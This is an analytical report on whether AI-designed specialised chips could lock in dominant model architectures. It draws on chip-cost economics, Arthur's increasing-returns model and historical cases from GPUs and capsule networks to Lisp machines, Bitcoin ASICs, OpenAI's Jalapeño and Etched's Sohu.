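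### Costs that AI does not remove

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a patterned plate called a mask, and every new chip design needs a new set. Khazraee and colleagues estimate that a set costs $65,000 for a 250-nanometre process, $2.25 million for 28 nanometres and $5.7 million for 16 nanometres. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives a similar estimate of $2–3 million for 28 nanometres, which adds $250 to the cost of each chip in a run of 10,000 but only $2.50 in a run of a million. Chips built for the dominant model architecture can reach the larger run much more easily.

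These costs limit how far N can fall. If a $50 million design consists of $35 million for labour and software tools and $15 million for masks, licensed circuits and packaging, a tenfold cut in labour and tool costs only reduces the total to $18.5 million. The proportions vary a lot between chips. Khazraee and colleagues found that masks made up as much as 90% of the one-off cost of some cryptocurrency chips on advanced processes, whereas items other than masks could reach 95% on old processes when a chip used many licensed circuits. AI should therefore save the most on chips with complicated logic.

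Older manufacturing processes offer another way to save money. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a deep-learning chip from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up typical workloads by at most 2.9 times, while each wafer costs 2.6 times as much. In its modelling, a specialised 12-nanometre design called Galileo outperformed Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes. If an architecture gains a lot from having its own chip, the chip's developer could give up some of that speed for cheaper manufacturing. But the estimate assumes the same memory bandwidth at every process size, so the owner of a 12-nanometre chip would still need to buy fast memory. Galileo also targets mainstream workloads, and a chip for a minor architecture might not perform as well.

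*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) examines the cost of serving DeepSeek-R1, a large mixture-of-experts model. GPU clusters can serve it cheaply, but a cluster costs $4–13 million and needs thousands of simultaneous users to keep it busy. A new architecture with few users would have trouble matching that serving cost, no matter how cheaply AI designed its chip. The paper identifies an opening for chips that serve small groups of users efficiently and whose cost depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Such chips could suit a state-space model, because its fixed-size state takes up less memory than a long KV cache.

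Making chip design cheaper also doesn't add manufacturing capacity. Thompson and Spanuth note that 25 manufacturers made cutting-edge chips at the start of the century, but by 2018 only three were still investing enough to stay at the cutting edge. When capacity is short, a company earning a lot from each wafer can outbid one testing a new architecture. AI would then produce more designs for the same supply of wafers, and most of those wafers would probably go to chips for the dominant architecture.

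### Delay and chip lifetime

*Defying Moore* puts the typical time from writing the RTL to having a working chip at about 18 months. AI can mainly shorten the design and verification stages. Until a chip designed for it is ready, a new architecture has to compete on hardware designed for its rival.

Even a one-year difference in development time can decide whether a specialized chip is profitable. Suppose users spend $60 million a year running a minor architecture, and a company could design a chip for $50 million that cuts those running costs by a factor of 1.5. The chip would save $20 million a year, so it would need two and a half years of use to break even. If interest in the architecture lasts four years from the start of design, the company loses money if the chip takes two years to arrive but makes money if it takes one.

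Chips for transformers carry the same risk, because the details of transformers keep changing. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) closely links the viability of custom chips to how stable and large their workloads are. It also notes that if a chip doesn't support an important operation, a CPU or GPU may have to run it, so the owner pays for both chips. If AI makes redesign fast enough, companies can take more of these risks and replace their transformer chips more often.

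Chips that companies already own also favour the incumbent architecture. Once a company has paid for them, it will compare the full cost of a new system with only the running cost of the old one. If running costs are 30% of the total, a rival that needs new chips has to cost less than 30% of the incumbent's original total. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, a term for outcomes that depend on past events as well as present conditions. The incumbent's advantage from existing chips ends when they wear out.

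Puffert's railway example shows how a choice can outlive the equipment it was made for. Railway companies almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new piece has to match the old ones, and a track width chosen for horse-drawn coal carts is still standard. AI companies also replace chips, software and models at different times, so a new model usually has to run on existing chips, and a new chip has to run existing models.

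### The workload feedback loop

Chip architects have the best data on models that people already use, so they test new chips mostly on those models. The finished chips run similar models well, which gives model designers more reason to build similar models. Architects then use those models to test the next generation of chips. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe this loop on Computer Architecture Today as a case of the Matthew effect, in which an early advantage attracts further advantages. The loop could also favor some designs over others within one family of architectures. In Google's simulations of the TPU 8i, for instance, the extra on-chip memory sped up mixture-of-experts models under a tight time limit only if they had fewer than 64 experts, few enough for the expert weights to fit in that memory.

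AI-run searches could strengthen the loop by fitting chips more closely to the listed workloads and by shortening the time between generations. Suppose a rival must initially match the incumbent using a third of its arithmetic. If each chip generation speeds up the incumbent by 30% more than the rival, then after three generations the rival must do so with about 15%. Three generations take six years if a new chip comes out every two years, but three years if one comes out every year.

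The same tools could also break the loop. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest having AI search for chips and algorithms that are efficient together, because unusual hardware currently goes unused for lack of software support, which no one provides until the hardware has users. They also favour making successful accelerators more programmable, as with YouTube's video chip, which hardwires only the compute-intensive parts of the task that seldom change. They acknowledge that standardising has a benefit, since improvements build on each other when everyone works on one kind of chip.

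### Arthur's model of increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied the general form of this loop in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He showed that if technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that may not be the best.

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, adopters who prefer technology A and adopters who prefer B arrive in random order, and each picks the technology with the higher payoff on arrival. In Puffert's numerical version, an adopter's preferred technology has an initial payoff of 10 and the other has 8, and each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten previous adopters of that technology. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even those who naturally prefer B get a higher payoff from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. In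 general, the critical lead is the gap in natural preference divided by the gain per adopter, which here is 2/0.1 = 20.

Before that point, A's lead goes up and down like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. It will eventually pass +20 or −20, but nobody can tell in advance which. If A gets ahead by 10, its chance of winning is about three in four. For chips, the adopters would be teams choosing an architecture, and the payoff would rise because each team's spending helps pay for better chips and software.

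Another version of the model, in which all adopters have the same preferences, can produce a bad result. The return from A starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while the return from B starts at 4 and rises by 3. Every adopter chooses A, even though B would give a higher return than A at any adoption level above 30. After 50 people have chosen A, its return is 15 and the unused B's is still 4, so a small subsidy for B achieves nothing. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, adds that a large subsidy could move the whole market to B.

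However, Arthur also found that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. This may apply to accelerators, since better software can only do so much for a transformer already at 60% utilisation, and once a search has trimmed a chip to fit transformers, there may be little left to remove. AI could bring transformer chips to that point sooner, which would give rivals a chance to catch up.

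### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad technology when a better one is available. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, history determines the choice but does no harm. In the second, people make a choice that turns out badly, though they couldn't have known better at the time. In the third, people know of a better, feasible option and still don't take it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but say only the third shows that a market has failed.

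They argue that the third degree needs very restrictive assumptions. In the version of Arthur's model where B is better in the long run, adopters who knew the payoffs and expected a large market could all choose B. If someone owned B, they could also pay early adopters to use it and recover the money later. With a hundred adopters, ten at each listed payoff, A yields 1,450 in total and B yields 1,750, so B's owner could afford to outbid A's.

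The evidence for famous cases of lock-in is also weaker than many accounts suggest. Arthur's 1983 paper called the QWERTY keyboard "manifestly inefficient" and cited a report that the Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the most dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and that they cited studies putting its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. They also reject the story that VHS video recorders beat a better format, Betamax. VHS used a larger cassette, which allowed a better combination of recording time and picture quality.

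Puffert replies that people seldom have the foresight this argument requires. A technology can win before anyone knows how good its competitors would have become, and the result may be costly even though nobody made an avoidable mistake. To reach his bad outcome, Arthur also assumes that nobody owns and promotes either technology.

Both replies apply in part to model architectures. Researchers publish many architectures openly, so a company that paid others to adopt one might not recover its money. But the company could own a chip designed for that architecture and profit from selling or using the chip. This gives a large company with its own chips and models a reason to sponsor a promising rival architecture. Foresight is the harder problem, because nobody knows how well a new architecture performs at scale until someone trains a large model with it. Most architecture lock-in would therefore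 probably be of the second degree. AI-driven design can help by estimating what a suitable chip would cost before anyone orders masks, but the sponsor still has to pay for the training run.

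## Past cases in which hardware favoured or froze a design

The six cases below offer some evidence on how long such advantages last. In each, hardware suited one design much better than its alternatives. The cases differ in how large a disadvantage the alternatives faced and in what removed it, if anything did.

### Graphics chips and neural networks

By 1999, a PC graphics card drew 3D scenes through a fixed series of circuits. They positioned triangles on the screen, lit them, covered them with images called textures and blended the result. Game developers could choose the textures and place the lights, but they couldn't change the formulas built into the circuits. An effect that those formulas didn't directly support, such as cartoon-style shading, had to run on the much slower CPU or take several passes through the circuits.

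Chip makers opened up this design within a few years. Nvidia's GeForce 3, released in 2001, could run short programs, called shaders, that developers wrote. By 2006 the GeForce 8800 did most of its work on a single pool of programmable cores. Demand for programmability came from the chips' existing market, because game studios wanted their games to look different from one another. Nvidia kept fixed circuits for steps that nearly every game shares, such as reading textures.

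By the end of the 1980s, researchers had backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. CPUs could run both but were too slow to train large networks. Nvidia removed this disadvantage in 2007 when it released CUDA, a system for writing general programs that run on its GPUs.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng compared GPU and CPU training of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). An Nvidia GPU trained them 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, with the biggest gains on the biggest networks. For a network with 45 million weights, a million training examples took about 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU. By their rough count, networks in several papers from around that time had only 1.6 to 3.8 million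 weights.

The speedup already depended on the network's structure. When each group of neurons received input from only one patch of the image, the work split into many small matrix multiplications, and the GPU's advantage fell to about tenfold. Copying data could also cancel the benefit. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, with 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic and the rest on copying data to and from the GPU. Raina and colleagues therefore kept all the weights in the GPU's memory throughout training.

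Old methods then began to set records. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using "good old on-line back-propagation", plain networks and graphics cards (GPUs). In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used convolutional networks on GPUs to get the best published results on two object-recognition benchmarks. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on two GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

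Training large networks on CPUs was possible but very expensive. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a network of similar size in a couple of days on only three machines with four GPUs each. Large labelled datasets such as ImageNet appeared in the same years, so faster chips don't fully explain the revival of neural networks.

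Even in this case, researchers changed the network to suit the chip. Each neuron took input from its own small window of the image, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero. The first GPU program reached 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. Coates and colleagues then grouped the neurons into blocks that shared a window, which turned the work into multiplications of small dense matrices. With this change, the main computations ran at 702 to 885 billion operations per second on a GTX 680 GPU, compared with 1,080 billion for an ordinary dense multiplication. GPUs thus removed a severe handicap for neural networks but gave a further advantage to those built from dense matrices.

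### Convolutions on Google's Edge TPU

Depthwise-separable convolutions became common in models for phones because they need less arithmetic than ordinary convolutions. Each filter in an ordinary convolution reads all of an image's channels at once (red, green and blue at the input, learned features in later layers). A depthwise-separable convolution applies a small filter to each channel separately and then mixes the channels in another step.

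Google's Edge TPU, a low-power accelerator for phones and other small devices, often gained little from this saving. *EfficientNet-EdgeTPU* (Gupta and Tan, 2019) reports that ordinary convolutions ran faster for some layer shapes despite doing more arithmetic, because they used the chip about three times as effectively. Gupta and Tan let an automated search choose between both kinds, using a simulator of the chip to predict each model's speed. The search used ordinary convolutions extensively in the early part of the network. The resulting model was more accurate than ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, and ran about ten times as fast on the Edge TPU.

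*Accelerator-Aware Neural Network Design Using AutoML* (Gupta and Akin, 2020) found that the faster type of convolution varied from layer to layer. A block of layers with an ordinary convolution was faster than a version with a depthwise convolution for one layer shape, but less than half as fast for another. Changing from 3-by-3 to 5-by-5 filters multiplied the arithmetic by 2.78. One layer then took 2.71 times as long, but another took only 35% longer.

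Gupta and Akin also designed MobileNetEdgeTPU for the Edge TPU in Google's Pixel 4 phone. It performs 990 million multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 210 million for MobileNetV3, an earlier phone model, yet it takes 30% less time on that chip. If both comparisons involve the same version of MobileNetV3, the new model reaches nearly seven times its utilisation:

(990 / 210) / 0.7 ≈ 6.7

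MobileNetEdgeTPU is the slower model on the phone's CPU, where running time follows the amount of arithmetic more closely, so its advantage depends on the chip it runs on.

Gupta and Tan excluded Swish and squeeze-and-excitation from the searches because full support would have required changes to the Edge TPU's compiler. Swish is a smooth function applied to a neuron's output, and squeeze-and-excitation rescales each channel. Both tend to make models slightly more accurate, but the gap in compiler support meant the searches couldn't find any model that used either operation.

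The bias was easy to work around because both kinds of convolution do similar work and an automated search could swap one for the other. Depthwise convolutions also kept their advantage on phone CPUs. *Searching for Fast Model Families on Datacenter Accelerators* found a similar mismatch between the amount of arithmetic and running time on larger chips, and its models also mixed the two kinds of convolution.

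Some of the penalty may come from software. Lavin (2024) found that EfficientNet, a family of models that relies mainly on depthwise-separable convolutions, achieved only 5–8% utilisation on an Nvidia A5000 GPU. A redesigned model, with kernels that run a whole block of layers together, reached 47–55%. Lavin changed both the model and the kernels, so the comparison doesn't show how much new kernels alone would have helped EfficientNet.

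### Capsule networks

Capsule networks were harder to adapt. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton published the best-known version in 2017, hoping to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as their difficulty recognising objects from new viewpoints. A capsule is a group of neurons whose output is a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. Capsules for parts, such as an eye or a nose, predict the vectors of capsules for whole objects, such as a face. The network gives more weight to predictions that agree.

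It does this through a procedure called routing. For part i and whole j:

1. The network computes a prediction, pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ, where uᵢ is the part's vector and Wᵢⱼ is a learned matrix.
2. It starts with an agreement score bᵢⱼ, for example zero.
3. It applies softmax to each part's scores to get weights cᵢⱼ.
4. It adds up the weighted predictions for each whole, Σᵢcᵢⱼpᵢⱼ, and shrinks the sum to a length below one. The result is the whole's vector, vⱼ.
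5. It adds the dot product of pᵢⱼ and vⱼ to bᵢⱼ, then repeats from step 3, often for three rounds in all.

Routing in a capsule network runs in rounds, each of which has to wait for the previous one, and it produces a large set of intermediate values for every image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design*, timed twelve capsule networks on Nvidia GPUs and found that routing took about 75% of the running time. During routing, a Tesla P100 used its arithmetic units at 38.6% of capacity on average and the units that load and store data at 85.9%. Larger batches didn't help, because different images can't share these intermediate values the way they share weights.

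Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google ran into such problems in their own research on capsules. Their 2019 paper, *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, argues that systems researchers keep improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks while gradually making new ideas harder to explore. According to *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey of the field, their capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of their convolutional network and a sixteenth of the weights. It still ran significantly slower in TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main software frameworks, and ran out of memory at much smaller model sizes. To be slower with a quarter of the arithmetic, the capsule model must have had less than a quarter of the convolutional network's hardware utilisation.

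Part of the cause was that engineers hand-tune kernels for only a few popular operations. Anyone who needs a different operation has two unattractive options. The first is to have a tool generate a new kernel. When Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary convolution, the result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. One tool did beat a hand-written capsule kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full model may need many kernels. The second option is to build capsules out of existing kernels, which gave the best performance but required the program to copy and rearrange about a hundred times as much data as necessary.

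Capsule networks may also have failed for reasons unrelated to hardware. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 versions on small images. In one set of networks with 16 capsules in each hidden layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. Routing should send information to different capsules depending on the image, but in the second and third layers it hardly varied between images. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute the inactive capsules to vanishing gradients, in which the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers. GPUs could train these networks, so a faster chip would not have fixed the problem. The best capsule model they cite scored 60% on ImageNet, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

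*Learning with Capsules* argues that nobody can properly test capsule networks at scale until the hardware and software limits are gone. The design may also be flawed, and slow experiments give researchers fewer chances to repair it. But custom hardware might not have helped much. Zhang and colleagues proposed adding processing units to a GPU's memory to handle routing, and on average their design ran capsule networks only 2.44 times as fast as the GPU alone. Another design might do better, and researchers are still trying to fit capsule networks to special hardware. For example, *FastCaps* (2025) prunes the network and simplifies routing so that it runs well on an FPGA.

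Part of the idea may have survived in transformer attention. *Learning with Capsules* points out that attention also compares vectors and favours those that agree. GPUs handle attention far better because it does this with large matrix multiplications and no repeated rounds.

### Moving software between GPUs and TPUs in 2023

Capsules are one example, chosen by people who had struggled with them. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) looked for the same problem in a broad sample of operations. They tested the frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX (which Google designed with TPUs in mind). From each, they took the 20 most-used functions and a random sample across the rest of the usage ranking. After excluding functions they couldn't test, they had 63 to 65 per framework.

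The study ran short tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a TPU v3-8, taking them from the frameworks' own test suites where possible. A function counted as failing if any of its tests failed.

| Framework | Functions failing on the GPU | Functions failing on the TPU | Slower on the TPU than on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

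The last column covers only tests that worked on both chips. Of the PyTorch functions, 81.4% took more than ten times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. The largest slowdown was in a sorting function, which took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Even among PyTorch's 20 most-used functions, 46% failed on the TPU.

A real training run would probably slow down less than these tests suggest when moved to different hardware. A TPU program may spend time compiling code and transferring data before it does any useful work, and this can take up a large share of a test lasting milliseconds. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training takes much longer. The table also describes software frameworks as they were around 2022.

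The chip itself was clearly not responsible for all the failures, because the TPU on which 44% of the PyTorch functions failed ran 97% of the JAX functions. Most JAX functions also ran faster there than on the GPU. The comparison is imperfect because the samples contained different functions. In TensorFlow and JAX, over 60% of failures occurred because nobody had implemented the operation for that chip or kind of input. Newer hardware didn't help either, as failure rates on the more advanced A100 GPU were within about a percentage point of those on the T4.

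Writing a missing kernel is easier than producing a new chip. If AI systems write good kernels cheaply, some of the disadvantages that Mince and colleagues measured should shrink, but capsule routing would still have steps that must run one after another.

### Lisp machines

Specialised hardware can also lose to general-purpose hardware. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research into the 1980s. A Lisp programmer does not have to specify in advance whether a variable will hold a number, a word or a list, so the computer has to check while the program runs. It also has to find and reuse memory the program no longer needs.

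Companies such as Symbolics sold computers built for this work. Each item in memory carried a few extra bits that recorded its type, and the processor checked them while it did the arithmetic. Ordinary processors needed extra instructions for the same checks. The resulting slowdown depended on the program, so no single figure describes it.

The advantage didn't last, because ordinary microprocessors improved by roughly 50% a year from the mid-1980s. At that pace, a fivefold lead disappears in about four years. Ordinary workstations sold in far larger numbers, which paid for frequent redesigns that the makers of Lisp machines couldn't match. Programmers also wrote better Lisp compilers that omitted many unnecessary checks. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Lisp continued to run on ordinary computers. Thompson and Spanuth's account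 predicts this pattern when general-purpose chips improve quickly.

### Bitcoin mining chips

Bitcoin mining is an extreme case of hardware specialisation. Miners compete to find a number that, when combined with a batch of transactions and put through a function called SHA-256 twice, gives a sufficiently small result. They can only search by trial and error, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses per second it can afford. Miners used CPUs in 2009, then GPUs, and from 2013 chips that compute only this function.

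A GPU now earns less from mining Bitcoin than its electricity costs. A modern mining chip makes thousands of times as many guesses for the same electricity. Bitcoin's rules also adjust the difficulty so that miners as a group succeed about once every ten minutes, so whenever some miners buy faster chips, everyone else's share of the reward falls.

Bitcoin mining chips have no other use, so their owners have a strong reason to oppose a change of hash function, which would make the chips worthless. Bitcoin's users are also an obstacle, because they would have to agree on a replacement and most have little reason to want one while SHA-256 remains secure.

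Other cryptocurrency communities have made the opposite choice. Monero's developers changed its mining function several times, partly to disable specialised chips. In 2019 they adopted RandomX, which makes miners run randomly generated programs. A chip that does this well has to be much like an ordinary CPU. In 2022 Ethereum abandoned mining, and chips designed for its mining function lost their main purpose.

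### When an advantage lasts

The table shows, for the disadvantaged design in each case, whether buyers in other markets paid for hardware that suited it and whether programmers could adapt the design to the hardware they already had.

| Disadvantaged design | Did other demand pay for suitable hardware? | Could programmers adapt it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural networks on CPUs | Yes, from video games | Only with thousands of processors | Ended by about 2012 |
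| New visual effects on fixed graphics circuits | Not needed, as game developers themselves wanted change | Partly, with extra passes | Largely ended from 2001 to 2006 |
| Depthwise convolutions on the Edge TPU | Yes, phones already had CPUs | Yes, by swapping in ordinary convolutions | Limited to certain chips and layer shapes |
| Capsule networks on GPUs | No | Not well so far | Continues |
| Lisp on ordinary processors | Yes, from workstation buyers | Yes, with better compilers | Ended by about 1990 |
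| Other functions on Bitcoin chips | Yes, but this doesn't help the chips' owners | No | Permanent for each chip |

The size of a hardware penalty does not reliably predict how long it lasts. Neural networks overcame a disadvantage of up to 72-fold because millions of people bought graphics cards for games. Capsule networks still face a penalty that may be much smaller, because nobody outside capsule network research needed hardware for routing and the field never grew large enough to pay for its own, much like the losing technology in Arthur's model.

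Adapting a design to existing chips is usually quicker than waiting for a new chip. Coates and colleagues adapted theirs by making neurons share an input window, and researchers later reworked state-space models to use matrix multiplications for the same reason. The adapted version may lose something that made the original attractive.

How much the main workload varies also affects whether fixed hardware stays useful. Game developers kept asking for new effects, so fixed graphics circuits became a handicap for the companies that made them. Bitcoin miners, by contrast, have needed the same hash function since 2009. AI lies between the two. Matrix multiplication has stayed central since AlexNet, but developers keep changing attention, number formats and the arrangement of layers. Chips that fix only the multiplication are therefore much less likely to become obsolete than chips that fix a whole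 model.

None of the six is a clear case of permanent architecture lock-in. Neural networks come closest, since they lacked affordable hardware for about two decades and proved superior once they had it. Nobody knows whether capsule networks are a good design that is losing or just a poor one. We also can't infer how often lock-in happens from these six cases, since they are well-known examples chosen for the role hardware played in them. If researchers gave up on a promising architecture because their first experiments ran too slowly, they may never have published anything about it.

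## Chips built around language models

A company that builds a chip for language models has to decide how much of today's models to fix in the circuit. The chip must also beat general-purpose chips, which have themselves become more specialised for neural networks. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) describes how Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have, since 2017, gained matrix units, then circuits that fetch blocks of data, then a separate memory for accumulating results. It finds that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium 3, which are also programmable, match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens.

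General chips also keep improving. Nvidia's Rubin systems, which began reaching customers in 2026, deliver an estimated 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its GB200 systems did at a similarly early stage. The estimate comes from *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis that uses figures from Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave.

### How OpenAI designed Jalapeño

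OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI designed it from scratch for running language models, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks. OpenAI did not design it for training, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia, as Axios reports in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

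The main aim was to reduce the time arithmetic units spend waiting for data. Each group of cores sits next to its own slice of memory, and programmers place weights and KV caches so that most reads stay local. One network handles the few ways cores usually combine their results, and a slower, more flexible one carries all other traffic. The chip therefore fixes the balance of memory, arithmetic and wiring, and the low-precision number formats its matrix units multiply, but not the form of attention, the number of layers or the layer width.

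AI systems shortened the cycle of changing, measuring and verifying the design, which let the team make major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. They also redesigned arithmetic circuits. According to OpenAI figures reported by Shan and colleagues, this saved 10% of the area of the matrix units and 8% of the area of the vector units, which handle element-by-element work. Shrinking the matrix units by 10% leaves room for at most 11% more of them in the same space, so these circuits can explain only a small part of the chip's advantage. OpenAI has since applied the same approach to AMD's hardware, so the benefit of AI-designed circuits is not confined to specialised chips.

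OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. The figure depends on where the count starts. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on OpenAI's conference talk, counts the nine months from the first RTL and dates the architectural concept to late 2024. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025, and still call that extremely fast. They credit AI, but also heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team. How much AI contributed is hard to measure because there is no comparable project without it.

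Much work also remained after tape-out. OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the scheduled output in late 2027, more than three years after work began. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also distinguishes a nine-month tape-out from a nine-month product. A rival architecture that needs its own chip would have to wait through the whole period, not only until tape-out.

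### Jalapeño's benchmark results

In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compared the chip with Nvidia's on three models whose weights are public. The test, SemiAnalysis's InferenceX, used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's peak work per watt, relative to Nvidia's | Time per request, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Top speed for one user, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
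|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times | 1.03 s and 1.80 s | 1,459 and 535 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s and 5.99 s | 700 and 169 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s and 5.31 s | 694 and 182 tokens/s |

Latency was 1.7 to 3.6 times lower. OpenAI also reports a 104-fold advantage on DeepSeek R1, but only when both chips generate text at the GB300's top speed. The GB300 reaches that speed only by serving very few users at once, which reduces its total output to 118 tokens per second per kilowatt.

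The comparison divides each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by rated power gives the output per chip, where Jalapeño leads by about 11% on GPT-OSS, while the GB300 leads by about 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi. OpenAI prefers output per watt because electricity limits how much computing it can install. A company short of chips rather than power might rank them differently.

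Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They consider the workload easy because each request is independent, whereas conversations and agents reuse long histories, which puts more strain on the caches and the software around the chip. They also think Rubin is a fairer comparison than the GB200 or GB300, since Rubin and Jalapeño both use HBM4, a newer and faster type of memory. Some of the measured advantage therefore comes from newer parts, and any new chip would have had it.

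Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin did in early results, and about as many per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Shan and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost per token three- to fivefold, so Jalapeño's results, which didn't use it, could improve considerably. OpenAI's comparison with the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 gives some idea of the method's effect. When the GB300 could predict several tokens at a time and Jalapeño only one, Jalapeño's advantage fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times in work per watt and from 3.6 to 2.2 times in latency.

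### Why OpenAI calls Jalapeño general

Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a "generalized" chip for running AI and reject early press descriptions of it as a chip for OpenAI's own models. The three test models support their view, because OpenAI had them running fast within two months even though it had not designed any of them together with the chip or included them in its original production plan. Each new model family needs new kernels, which AI now largely writes.

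The chip's matrix units also handle small and awkwardly shaped matrices that would leave much of a TPU's large grid idle, so model designers have less reason to round their layer widths to suit the hardware. The chip has ordinary scalar and vector cores too, which OpenAI's engineers used to run a fluid simulation and the video game Doom. This shows that the chip can run many kinds of programs, though not that it runs them efficiently.

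OpenAI also chose not to build separate chips for prefill and decode. Suppose a company splits its capacity equally between the two, and demand then shifts so that prefill makes up 70% of the work. The prefill chips reach their limit when the system is at only 71% of its total capacity, leaving 57% of the decode capacity idle. Every Jalapeño chip can do either job. Shan and colleagues accept that separate pools can still win when demand is large and predictable. A new model architecture could change the balance between the phases more sharply than a change in customers' habits would, so a chip that handles both also offers some protection against architectural change.

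All of this evidence comes from three mixture-of-experts transformers, and OpenAI has published no results for a state-space model. Such a model might run fairly well on Jalapeño, because the chip's designers worked to remove the small fixed delays that slow long chains of small steps on a GPU. But the chip relies on fetching data before the cores need it, so an architecture with unpredictable memory access could run badly.

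Jalapeño may fit OpenAI's own models more closely than others. OpenAI reports that the chip's advantage grew on its most advanced models in internal tests, and suggests that larger workloads suit the chip better. But against the same Nvidia chip, Jalapeño's gain in work per watt was smaller on Kimi, with a trillion weights, than on DeepSeek R1, with 670 billion. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI's architects knew the company's future models when they chose the chip's proportions. If so, the chip gives OpenAI a modest reason to keep building similar models.

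### Etched's bet on transformers

In 2024, the startup Etched announced Sohu, a far more restrictive chip. Etched said Sohu would run every kind of transformer, including those for images and video, but no convolutional or recurrent networks (recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time). In return, the company said, one server with eight Sohus would replace 160 Nvidia H100 GPUs, a twentyfold gain per chip.

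Etched also explicitly argued that chips like Sohu would lock in transformers. It called their arrival "the point of no return", because a new architecture would start on GPUs and have to outperform transformers running on Sohu. With a twentyfold gap between the chips, a rival of equal quality would need to cost a twentieth as much to run as a transformer on the same GPU. Laboratories would also be spending so much on each training run that few would risk one on an unproven design.

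Etched itself pointed out a gap in the argument when it wrote that it would also build a chip for a better architecture if one appeared. A rival architecture would then only need to show enough promise on GPUs to attract a chip maker. The argument also depends on GPUs not improving. Etched claimed roughly a tenfold lead over Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. A 5.4-fold improvement from Blackwell to Rubin would reduce that lead to about twofold, although Etched's figure is per chip and the Rubin figure is per megawatt.

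Etched delivered its first rack in July 2026, to the trading firm Jane Street. By then the company was describing a different kind of product. Its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) presents complete systems for large mixture-of-experts models, long texts and agents, and does not mention the name Sohu or a restriction to transformers.

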